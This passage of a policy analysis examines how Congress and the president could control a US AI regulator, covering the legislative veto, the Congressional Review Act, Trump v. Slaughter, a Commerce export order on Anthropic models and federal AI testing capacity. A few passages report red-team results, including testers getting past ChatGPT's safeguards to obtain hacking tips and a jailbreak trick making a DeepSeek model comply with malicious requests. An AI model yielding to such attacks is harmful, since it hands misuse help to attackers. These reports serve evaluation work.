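For fifty years Congress had a more direct tool, the legislative veto. A statute would give the executive branch a power but let one or both chambers, or even a committee, block particular uses of it without the president's signature. *The Legislative Veto* (Fisher, 1993) traces the device to President Herbert Hoover, who wanted authority to reorganize the government. Congress granted it in 1932 on the condition that either chamber could reject his plans within 60 days. Both sides gained, because the president could act without a new law and Congress could delegate more without giving up control.

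The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause extreme hardship. The House of Representatives reversed the decision for him and five others under an immigration statute that let either chamber veto such suspensions on its own. The Court held that the House's vote changed people's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which the Constitution requires both chambers to pass and send to the president. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed a ruling against a two-chamber veto over Federal Trade Commission rules.

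Justice Byron White warned in his *Chadha* dissent that Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or hand its lawmaking to agencies. He also thought it odd that an agency could make binding rules without a vote in Congress, while Congress couldn't stop them without passing a law. The decision shifted more power to agencies because courts have usually struck out the veto and left the agency's power in place. If Congress put a one-chamber veto in an AI statute today, the agency would probably keep its delegated power without being subject to the veto. Postell (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should overrule *Chadha* if it won't revive the nondelegation doctrine.

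Congress kept enacting legislative vetoes anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 between the decision and the end of 2013. Many require an agency to get a committee's approval before moving money between programs. These vetoes have no legal force, but agencies often comply because the same committees write their budgets every year.

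Fisher describes how this worked at NASA. In 1984 President Reagan signaled that his administration would ignore committee vetoes, including a requirement that NASA get the committees' permission to exceed its spending caps. The House Appropriations Committee replied that it would repeal both the requirement and NASA's authority to exceed the caps. NASA would then have needed a new law for every overrun, so its administrator promised in a letter to keep asking the committees for permission. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the Pentagon's requests to shift funds rose from about 40 a year to nearly 70 after *Chadha*.

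Appropriators could influence an AI agency in the same way. But informal approval gives a few committee members influence that voters can't easily see, so it adds less legitimacy than a recorded vote. Appropriators could also use a rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids the agency to spend money on a particular rule. Riders are binding law, and a president who objects to one has to veto the whole bill.

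### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 replaced the legislative veto with a faster way to pass a law against a rule. It works as follows:

1. The agency sends the final rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office.
2. A major rule, usually one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, must normally wait 60 days before it takes effect.
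3. Members have about 60 days of session to introduce a resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, 30 members can force it out of committee, debate is limited to 10 hours, and opponents can't filibuster.
4. If both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule is void and the ban on reissuing one that is "substantially the same" applies.

Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters mostly after a change of administration. If a session ends too soon for Congress to finish reviewing a rule, the next Congress gets a new review period. Congress cancelled one rule before 2017, then 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and at least 16 in 2025. Each time, the new president's party held both chambers, and nearly all the rules came from the previous administration.

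An update issued in the autumn of an election year would go before the next Congress for review. Updates issued in the spring would usually avoid that review, as NHTSA's braking rule of May 2024 did. An AI agency that revises a rule every year could therefore protect its updates by issuing them each spring.

The agency should also send Congress every update, however small. Schmitt (2025), in *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report*, argues that Congress can still repeal rules an agency never submitted, which would greatly expand the number open to repeal. In 2018 Congress repealed a five-year-old bulletin on car loans that had never been submitted.

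The ban on similar rules could do more damage than the cancellation. Suppose the agency lowers the compute threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations and Congress disapproves, restoring the old threshold. A year later, the agency might have strong new evidence for 6 × 10^25 but might not risk adopting it, because the act doesn't define "substantially the same". Congress could avoid this by stating in the AI statute that disapproving one update doesn't prevent a later one based on new evidence.

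### The REINS Act

The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would prevent major rules from taking effect unless Congress approved them. The House has passed versions of it several times since 2011, most recently in 2023, but the Senate never has. Under the 2023 version, the agency would send a major rule to Congress, and both chambers would have 70 session days to pass a resolution approving it, with limited debate and no filibuster. The president would then have to sign the resolution. In an emergency, the president could put a major rule into force for 90 days while Congress decided. Other rules would still take effect unless Congress disapproved.

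Requiring members of Congress to vote for every costly rule answers the democratic objection to delegation better than any other tool. The process would also be quicker than ordinary lawmaking, since a committee couldn't keep the resolution from a vote. But either chamber could stop a rule by doing nothing, which amounts to a one-chamber veto that *Chadha* permits.

The history of reorganization plans suggests that an agency might let a delegated power lapse if both chambers have to approve its use. In 1984 Congress replaced its one-chamber veto over these plans with a requirement that both chambers approve them. According to Fisher, the Reagan administration found the new procedure so burdensome that it didn't ask Congress to renew the power to submit plans.

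An annual AI rule would face the same burden. If each year's changes were major, the agency could update its tests only as often as Congress approved them, and a single missed vote would leave last year's rule in place. Congress would lose most of the benefit of the agency's speed. The agency might also split a large update into small ones to stay under the $100 million threshold, or stop proposing the updates that mattered most.

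### Systems that sort or time-limit delegations

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, when Maine's legislature gives an agency the power to make rules, it must classify those rules as "routine technical" or "major substantive". The agency can adopt routine rules without going to the legislature. Major rules go to the legislature first and take effect unless it rejects them through a measure signed by the governor. An AI statute could treat changes to test procedures as routine and changes to the threshold as major.

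European Union laws can empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make rules called "delegated acts". These grants of power follow a standard form, and each must define its objectives, content, scope and duration. Many last five years and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Either body can also revoke the power, or block an individual act during an objection period, usually two months. The foundation notes that they block very few. Congress couldn't copy this exactly, because *Chadha* rules out a veto by one chamber.

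The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the Commission can amend that threshold through delegated acts as technology changes. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an amendment, and either can extend this to six. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Commission had not used the power by July 2025, when its guidelines for developers kept the original threshold.

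California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. Legislators must then pass a bill to change them. The first recommendations aren't due until 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether legislators will act on them. Even if they don't, an annual report makes it harder for them to claim that they didn't know a definition was out of date.

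An expiry date can force a legislature to reconsider a power it has delegated, but a badly designed one can stop the agency from updating its rules. The foundation's drafting template ends an agency's rulemaking power after 10 years unless Congress renews it, but doesn't specify what happens to the existing rules. If they stayed in force, companies would have to follow rules that the agency could not revise. Since Congress often misses renewal dates, an AI statute should probably let the agency keep updating existing rules after the deadline and end only its power to create new kinds of duties.

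### Which controls leave room for annual updates

| Control | If legislators do nothing | Time added to each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress and a fixed wait | The update takes effect | Often 30 to 60 days |
| Congressional Review Act | The update takes effect | Normally 60 days for a major rule |
| EU AI Act threshold power | The update takes effect | Three to six months |
| REINS Act, for major rules | The update fails | Up to 70 days of session |
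| SB 53 | The old definition stays | However long a new statute takes |

The middle column matters most, because legislators usually do nothing. The first three controls let legislators intervene without requiring them to act on every update. REINS and SB 53 would leave an outdated threshold in place if legislators were too busy or divided to act.

A fixed waiting period probably offers the best tradeoff between control and delay for an AI rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court cited such provisions with approval in *Chadha* itself, and that Congress can let a measure take partial effect during the wait. An agency could therefore require developers to report a newly discovered danger immediately, while a new testing duty waited 30 days. Requiring the agency to make findings adds little further delay, since it needs evidence to defend the rule in court anyway,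 and recurring deadlines can speed up rulemaking.

These low-effort controls are much weaker when the president wants the agency to depart from the statute. A fixed waiting period only gives Congress time to object, and the president can veto a resolution of disapproval. Congress has more leverage through the budget, but cutting an AI agency's funds could also weaken the testing that the statute was meant to secure.

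## Presidential control of regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has the least control over an agency when the president wants the agency to depart from its statute. For most of the past century, Congress could partly remedy this by giving regulatory power to officials the president couldn't freely fire. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled this out for nearly every agency that regulates companies. The fourth premise, that the agency will serve the aims of the statute, therefore depends much more on who is president.

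### The parts of agency independence

Congress made agencies independent by combining up to five features. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had three of them from the start. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

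| Feature | Purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Keep members in office across elections | Lawful, but the president can end a term early |
| Removal only for cause | Stop the president from firing members over policy | Unconstitutional for agencies with executive power, except the Federal Reserve |
| Party balance | Give the minority party a voice | Still in many statutes, but the president can fire the minority's members |
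| Own funding | Protect the agency from yearly budget fights | Lawful, but the president's appointees control the spending |
| Freedom from White House review | Let the agency issue rules without clearing them first | Ended by executive order in 2025, except for monetary policy |

Most of the other features depended on the rule that the president could remove officials only for cause. If the president can fire an official at any time, the end date of the official's term is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor", in the words of the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The president can also undo party balance by firing members of the other party. President Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC in March 2025, and by June 2026 it had only two commissioners.

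### The decision in Trump v. Slaughter

One of the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Trump had accused her only of being out of step with his administration's priorities, not of misconduct. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection on the theory that its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and held the protection unconstitutional.

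Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. An agency uses that power whenever it applies an act of Congress to private parties, whether it writes a rule, decides a case or files a lawsuit. The people who run the agency must therefore answer to the president, and Roberts held that they do so only if the president can fire them for any reason.

Roberts also argued that when one elected person is responsible for the whole executive branch, voters know whom to thank and "whom to blame". In his view, officials who are independent of the president often just become more obedient to Congress rather than becoming neutral experts. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, written before she joined the Court, that made a similar point about Congress's influence.

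Kagan and Justice Jackson nonetheless joined Justice Sotomayor's dissent. Sotomayor agreed that accountability is valuable but argued that stability and impartial administration are constitutional values too. Presidents already had a good deal of influence over the FTC, because they chose its chair, shaped its budget and could remove commissioners for misconduct. Its priorities had shifted under each recent president. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this balance, and Sotomayor thought the Court should have left that balance to them.

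Independent agencies already changed direction after elections to some extent before *Slaughter*, as the dissent's account of the FTC shows. But staggered terms slowed the change, and members of the other party could stay and object. A president can now replace an agency's whole leadership in a day, although the Senate must still confirm permanent successors.

An AI regulator that wrote binding rules, issued licences or fined developers would clearly fall under the ruling. The three bills of early December would put their regulators in the Commerce Department, whose leaders were never protected from being fired by the president at will. For these bills, *Slaughter* mainly rules out an alternative Congress might have chosen, a regulator whose leaders had that protection.

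### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook remain a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, during her lawsuit. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Governors serve 14-year terms and the president may remove them only "for cause". The Court ruled for Cook because Trump hadn't given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them.

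Roberts also wrote this opinion, and he used history to explain the different treatment. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791, and its directors answered to private shareholders. The president appointed only five of its successor's 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political interference would damage the nation's credit. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

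A supporter of an independent AI regulator could argue that a president may want a popular AI model on the market and leave the risk to a successor, just as a president may want low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. Sotomayor asked why the principle should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy.

The argument would probably fail, because the exception rests on the age of the tradition. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies might need a precedent from the founding era, and safety testing of a new technology has no obvious one. The votes are also unfavorable. Three of the five justices in the *Cook* majority dissented in *Slaughter*, so the same majority would extend the exception to AI only if both Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh agreed.

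Roberts confirmed the exception "without very extensive reasoning", according to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Another commentary, in the law journal Just Security, criticizes him for borrowing a historical test from a gun-rights case without addressing the problems it raises. Thin reasoning makes the exception easier to dispute, and challengers could use that to narrow it or to widen it.

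Congress couldn't avoid presidential control by giving AI safety rulemaking to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts warned that the decision doesn't endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

A more promising option is an independent body with no executive power. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. Congress could probably set up a group of scientists, protected from removal by the president, to study frontier models and publish what they find. A Commerce official under the president would make the binding decisions. The scientists might have to rely on that official to force a developer to cooperate, since the Court hasn't said how much an independent investigator can compel private companies to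 do.

### White House review of independent agencies

The president had gained more control over independent agencies even before *Slaughter*. Since the 1980s, the White House's OIRA had reviewed significant rules from ordinary executive agencies but generally not those from independent agencies. A February 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) extended this review to independent agencies, covering both proposed and final rules.

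The order also lets the White House budget office stop an independent agency from spending on a particular activity, as long as the restriction is consistent with law. Each agency must create a White House liaison post. Agency employees may not advance a legal position that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's unless one of them authorizes it. The Federal Reserve is exempt when it sets monetary policy but not when it supervises banks.

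Before June 2026, a commissioner who resisted these instructions could try to rely on removal protection, but now the president can fire the commissioner. A later president could revoke the order and give agencies back some independence, but could reinstate it just as easily. Congress could exempt an AI agency's rules from OIRA review, but the president could still dismiss the agency's leaders over a rule.

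### The cost of changing aims

In the delegation model, *a* is how far the agency's aim is from what Congress wants, and Congress loses *a*² on average if the agency chooses freely. Suppose the presidency alternates between two parties every four years, and *a* is 1 under the first party's president, making the agency slightly stricter than Congress wants, and −5 under the second party's, making it much looser. The shock is equally likely to be +3 or −3, so Congress would lose 9 by writing the policy itself.

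| Period | Agency chooses freely | Agency chooses between −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First president, *a* = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second president, *a* = −5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Average over both | 13 | 6.5 |

If Congress considers only the first president's officials, it expects delegation to cut its loss from 9 to 1, so it delegates without limits. But its loss averages 13 over eight years, so writing the policy itself would have been better. The officials it trusted can't prevent this, because their successors inherit the same powers.

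The two aims average −2. If the agency stayed at −2 throughout, Congress's loss would be only 4. The other 9 comes from the swings and equals the variance of the agency's aim. This is the best theoretical argument for insulation, because it doesn't assume that insulated officials agree with Congress any more than the president's appointees do on average.

Since Congress can no longer protect the officials, it has more reason to limit their choices. In the example, a range from −3 to 3 cuts the average loss to 6.5, which makes delegation better than a fixed statute again. But when the shock is −3, the second president's officials want a policy of −2, which the range allows, so Congress still loses 25.

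The model exaggerates the swings in published rules, because new officials must normally go through notice and comment before replacing one. It is more accurate for decisions that take effect immediately, such as granting a licence or dropping an investigation.

Congress would also struggle to take the power back after the second president took office, because the president could veto the bill. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, called this a "ratchet effect" in a separate opinion. An expiry date would reverse the effect, because the president would then need Congress's help to keep the power. But a president who opposes regulation could let the power lapse.

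### Democratic control and technical judgment

Some decisions about AI safety belong with elected officials. If voters elect a president who promised to accept more risk in return for faster medical research, it is hard to justify letting a board appointed by the previous president block that policy for years. The president can also coordinate the intelligence agencies, the military and the Commerce Department in an emergency, which an independent commission couldn't do.

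This argument is much weaker for measurements. Voters can legitimately change how much risk the country accepts, but whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is a factual question. Scientists who could lose their jobs over an unwelcome test result have a reason to soften it. Softened results might also mislead officials in later administrations, who would rely on the same records.

Insulating agencies from the president can also protect companies. Gorsuch agreed that the president must be able to fire commissioners, but he was alarmed by how many powers the president now controls at once. A company that survives an investigation by one agency could face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution under a third. He pointed to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who in 2025 threatened broadcasters with "additional work" for the agency after objecting to a late-night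 host's remarks. Sotomayor shared the concern and added that a president could use the same powers to reward allies.

AI developers are especially exposed to retaliation because they deal with the government in many areas, including contracts, exports and power for data centers. A developer that fears retaliation may report incidents less candidly or avoid criticizing a bad rule, and the regulator would then know less about the risks.

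Gorsuch wants the Court to respond by enforcing the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly, since Congress may have granted broad powers only because it expected independent officials to use them. No other justice joined his opinion. If more justices agreed, a vague AI statute would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than it is now.

### The export-licence order against Anthropic

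Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 that shows how quickly an agency under the president's control can act. The company would need a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the step unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter and that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance.

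Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order on frontier models, which couldn't be read to authorize mandatory licensing. The letter relied on export controls instead, so it didn't formally contradict the order. But its requirement, which was aimed at foreigners, also took the models away from Americans.

The department backed down within 18 days. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Its letter noted, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported.

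It is hard to tell whether the department was serving the purpose of the export laws. Its stated reason fits them well. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department also relented once there were new safeguards, which suggests that security was a real concern. And Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day of the partial release, OpenAI gave its new model only to a short list of government-approved partners.

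On the other hand, the letter covered all foreign nationals, a far larger group than Chinese and Russian intelligence officers. It applied to one company, and the government didn't publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time. Officials in a hurry might well have written too broad an order, so none of this proves retaliation, but outsiders had no published evidence to rule it out.

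The secrecy also weakens Roberts's argument about accountability. Voters could see that the administration had acted, but without seeing the order and the evidence behind it, they couldn't judge whether it had acted well.

Removal protection wouldn't have changed anything here, because the Commerce secretary has always served at the president's pleasure. The order lacked procedural safeguards because the main export-control statute, from 2018, exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for public comment and court review. That exemption made the order fast but also hard to challenge. An AI statute could allow equally fast emergency orders but require the agency to publish its reasons within days, leaving out classified details, and to give the company a quick hearing.

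### Protections that remain

Detailed statutory duties are now the most reliable protection against presidential control, and the end of Chevron deference makes them stronger. The president can tell every federal employee how to read an AI statute, but judges no longer have to accept that reading. If Congress requires AI models to be tested for biological weapons risk before release, a new administration can't make the tests optional by reinterpreting the statute and would need a new law.

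Courts can also stop an agency from dropping a rule without a good reason. In the 1983 airbag case, NHTSA had scrapped a requirement from the previous administration, and the change of president didn't excuse the agency from explaining its decision.

Courts are a much weaker check when an agency keeps a rule but stops enforcing it. In *Slaughter*, Roberts repeated that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue people who break the law. Congress could reduce the problem by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties too, as it does for children's online privacy.

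Political interference is harder to hide when a statute requires the agency to make specific findings before it acts. For example, a statute might let the agency exempt a model only after publishing its test results and finding that the model gives no substantial help with mass-casualty weapons. An official who wanted to exempt a dangerous model for political reasons would have to misstate the results or explain them away, and a court could review the explanation. The protection is weaker if the same official controls the tests, because judges usually defer to an agency's technical predictions.

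The agency's scientists are therefore important, but their jobs are less secure than they were. Civil-service law protects most career staff from arbitrary dismissal, with an exception for jobs that involve making or advocating policy. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that extends the exception to "tens of thousands" more positions. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that the ruling may affect civil-service tenure, although the Court didn't address it. Congress could specify in an AI statute that testing jobs aren't policy jobs. This would also help with recruitment, since Gailmard and Patty's model implies that secure tenure encourages officials to become experts.

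Advisory panels are easy to create, but agencies can often ignore them. The Clean Air Act makes this harder. If the Environmental Protection Agency proposes an air quality standard that departs from its scientific committee's advice in an important respect, it must explain why, and opponents can use the explanation in court. But an administration can still replace the advisers. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee. An AI panel would be more secure if Congress or an outside scientific body chose its members, which should be lawful as long as the panel only gives advice.

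Congress could still create a multimember commission and require a quorum or a supermajority vote before it acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that a supermajority rule could force the president's party to win over a member of the minority party, though it could also slow decisions. The president could respond by firing the minority party's members and leaving their seats empty. The commission then couldn't issue any rules, which would suit a president who wanted no AI regulation. These voting rules therefore work only if the statute's safety duties bind developers even when the commission can't act.

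## Whether an agency can know enough and act fast enough

The fifth premise of the argument for delegation is that an AI agency can understand the models it regulates well enough and change its rules in time. If it can't do both, it can fail even with clear legal power and a cooperative president.

### Skill, access and judgment

An agency deciding whether a developer may release a new model needs engineers who can find out what the model can do. It also needs the model itself, the developer's own test results and some idea of how the company plans to use it. Congress can pay for the engineers and order developers to cooperate. But the agency then has to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits, and engineering skill doesn't settle that.

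### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal government's main frontier AI testers work at a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that publishes voluntary standards and can't enforce them. The Commerce Department set up the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the AI industry's primary point of contact in government, according to NIST (2025). By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

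The center gets about $10 million a year from Congress, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 and leave nothing for computing. IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned to it.

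The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares the British budget with the center's $10 million appropriation alone and gets a ratio of eight to one. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The UK institute can't regulate companies either, but it works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

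Low pay makes it harder for the center to hire. The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Some people choose government work anyway. One of the UK institute's lead testers chose it over a technology job in San Francisco, as a "zealot" would in Gailmard and Patty's model. Transformer wrote in mid-2026 that the American center, though small, was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

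Its leadership has been much less stable. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the institute had no permanent head and faced layoffs. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director has run the center since then in addition to his main job.

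The administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, according to Transformer, and Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials about reports of the order. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a story in The Information relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

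The center would benefit from more influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department's export-licence letter of June 2026, but Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president debated and settled the matter among themselves.

Congress has considered several remedies. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Trahan's office describes a plan to authorize $100 million a year for the center and let it pay experts more than the ordinary scale allows. The House Science Committee advanced a narrower bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026)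 would give the center a statutory basis for five years and authorize $20 million a year. It would also let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, but it expressly withholds any power to make or enforce rules.

These obstacles to technical skill are mostly political. Britain has built a strong testing team for a tiny fraction of what the American government spends. An American agency may find it harder to keep such a team together through changes of leadership than to pay for it.

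### What a government test can find

In 2026, testers at the UK institute took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

The test showed that skilled attackers could beat the safeguards in less than a day. It didn't measure how much the tips would help a criminal who could also search the internet, or how many other weaknesses would remain after a fix.

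A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose testers make 300 attempts, chosen at random from everything real attackers would try, and all of them fail. The testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 percent. At a 1 percent success rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the danger could be greater.

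Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities. IFP notes that performance increasingly depends on the software tools around a model, so testers have to experiment to find the combination that works best. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it failed a task or the question was faulty.

Government testers have some advantages over a developer's own staff. They have no product to sell, and they can use classified information about weapons and consult specialists at the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

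Outsiders can't easily judge how much the American center contributes. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities in models they released in mid-2026, and credited the American center with none. The center may have found problems that the companies didn't mention, but the public can't check because of the halt to publication.

### Access to what developers know

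The center's best-known published work covers models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent. The center didn't need DeepSeek's permission to run these tests.

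An agency needs developers' permission to test most leading American models before release, because the developers keep them on private servers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. No federal law requires a company to sign such an agreement. IFP says that competition leads companies to keep secret much of what they know about frontier models, and that briefings for policymakers tend to be rare and heavily edited.

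The House Science Committee's bill would keep testing voluntary. It would also bar any government from using information a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activities. Developers would have less reason to hide unfavorable findings, but rulemakers could do little with what they learned. If a shared model turned out to help with biological weapons, the agency would need independent evidence before it could act against the developer on that basis.

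Drug law requires a company to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial data before it can sell a new drug, and the agency relies on that data when it decides whether to approve the drug. An AI statute could impose a similar duty on developers and protect their trade secrets from publication. The agency would still depend on developers for much of its information, which is one way regulatory capture can begin, but it could check that information against its own tests.

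### Deciding how much risk to accept

How much risk to accept is a question of values, but agencies have a reason to present it as a scientific one, because courts defer to them most on technical questions. The law professor Wendy Wagner described this practice in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). It deprives voters of a debate about values and encourages opponents who object to the policy to attack the science instead.

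The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a better model. In 1986 it adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Anyone could see that value judgment and dispute it, and engineers could work out how to design a reactor that met it. AI risk is much harder to express as one number, because researchers have little accident data and people are trying to cause some of the harms. Congress could still state which harms matter most and how much doubt about a system's safety is enough to delay its release. Without that guidance, even an agency with an excellent laboratory would have to guess at these priorities and wouldn't know enough to set the rules.

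### How long federal rules take

In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 16 significant rules from four agencies took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. In 2012, GAO found that 58 major workplace safety standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration since 1981 took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. A few very slow rules pull up averages like these, so the typical rule probably took less time.

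The measured length of a rulemaking also depends heavily on when the count starts. NHTSA spent about 19 of the braking rule's 30 months getting to a proposal, and a study that counted only from the proposal would leave those months out.

AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and had its successor, GPT-5.6, ready by late June. A developer that released a model every three months would release about ten in the time it took to write the braking standard. Not every release changes the risks, but one that does may come out before an agency can finish a new rule.

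### The debate over ossification

Many legal scholars think that procedural requirements and lawsuits have made rulemaking rigid, a claim known as the ossification thesis. Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) is a standard statement of it. When a court strikes down a rule because the agency neglected an objection, agencies write longer justifications for the next one. Presidents and Congress also require more analyses. Each rule then takes so much effort that officials avoid starting new ones or reopening old ones.

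Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that after early defeats in court, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) largely turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls. Recalls were easier to defend, but they fixed defects in existing cars and did much less to make new designs safer.

The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the law professor Jason Webb Yackee tested the thesis on a much larger scale in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on federal agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly. If procedure had ossified rulemaking, agencies should have issued few rules, and rules with more procedural requirements should have taken longer to finish. Extra procedures were instead associated with faster completion at first, although the effect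 weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and again found only weak and mixed evidence of a serious problem.

Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor and uncontested, so a study of all rules can miss severe delays in the few that matter most. A count of finished rules also leaves out rules that agencies never attempted. Yackee and Yackee's results refute the broad claim that agencies can hardly make rules at all. But the first AI safety rule would probably be expensive and contested, so Pierce's slow cases are a better guide to how long it would take.

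Later updates could go faster. Medicare revises its payment rates for doctors every year through ordinary notice and comment, even though the rules are long, expensive and often controversial. It usually publishes a proposal in July and a final rule in November that takes effect in January. But Medicare has a large staff and decades of practice, and everyone involved knows that doctors need new rates by January. An AI agency would also need enough staff to keep to a yearly schedule.

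Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that deadlines shorten rulemaking only modestly. They also warn that an agency may neglect other work to meet a deadline. If the agency still misses it, a court will normally just order it to act by a later date.

### Skipping comment for good cause

The APA lets an agency issue a rule without prior comment if it has "good cause" to find that the usual procedure is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO found that agencies published about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them, though some of those relied on exemptions other than good cause.

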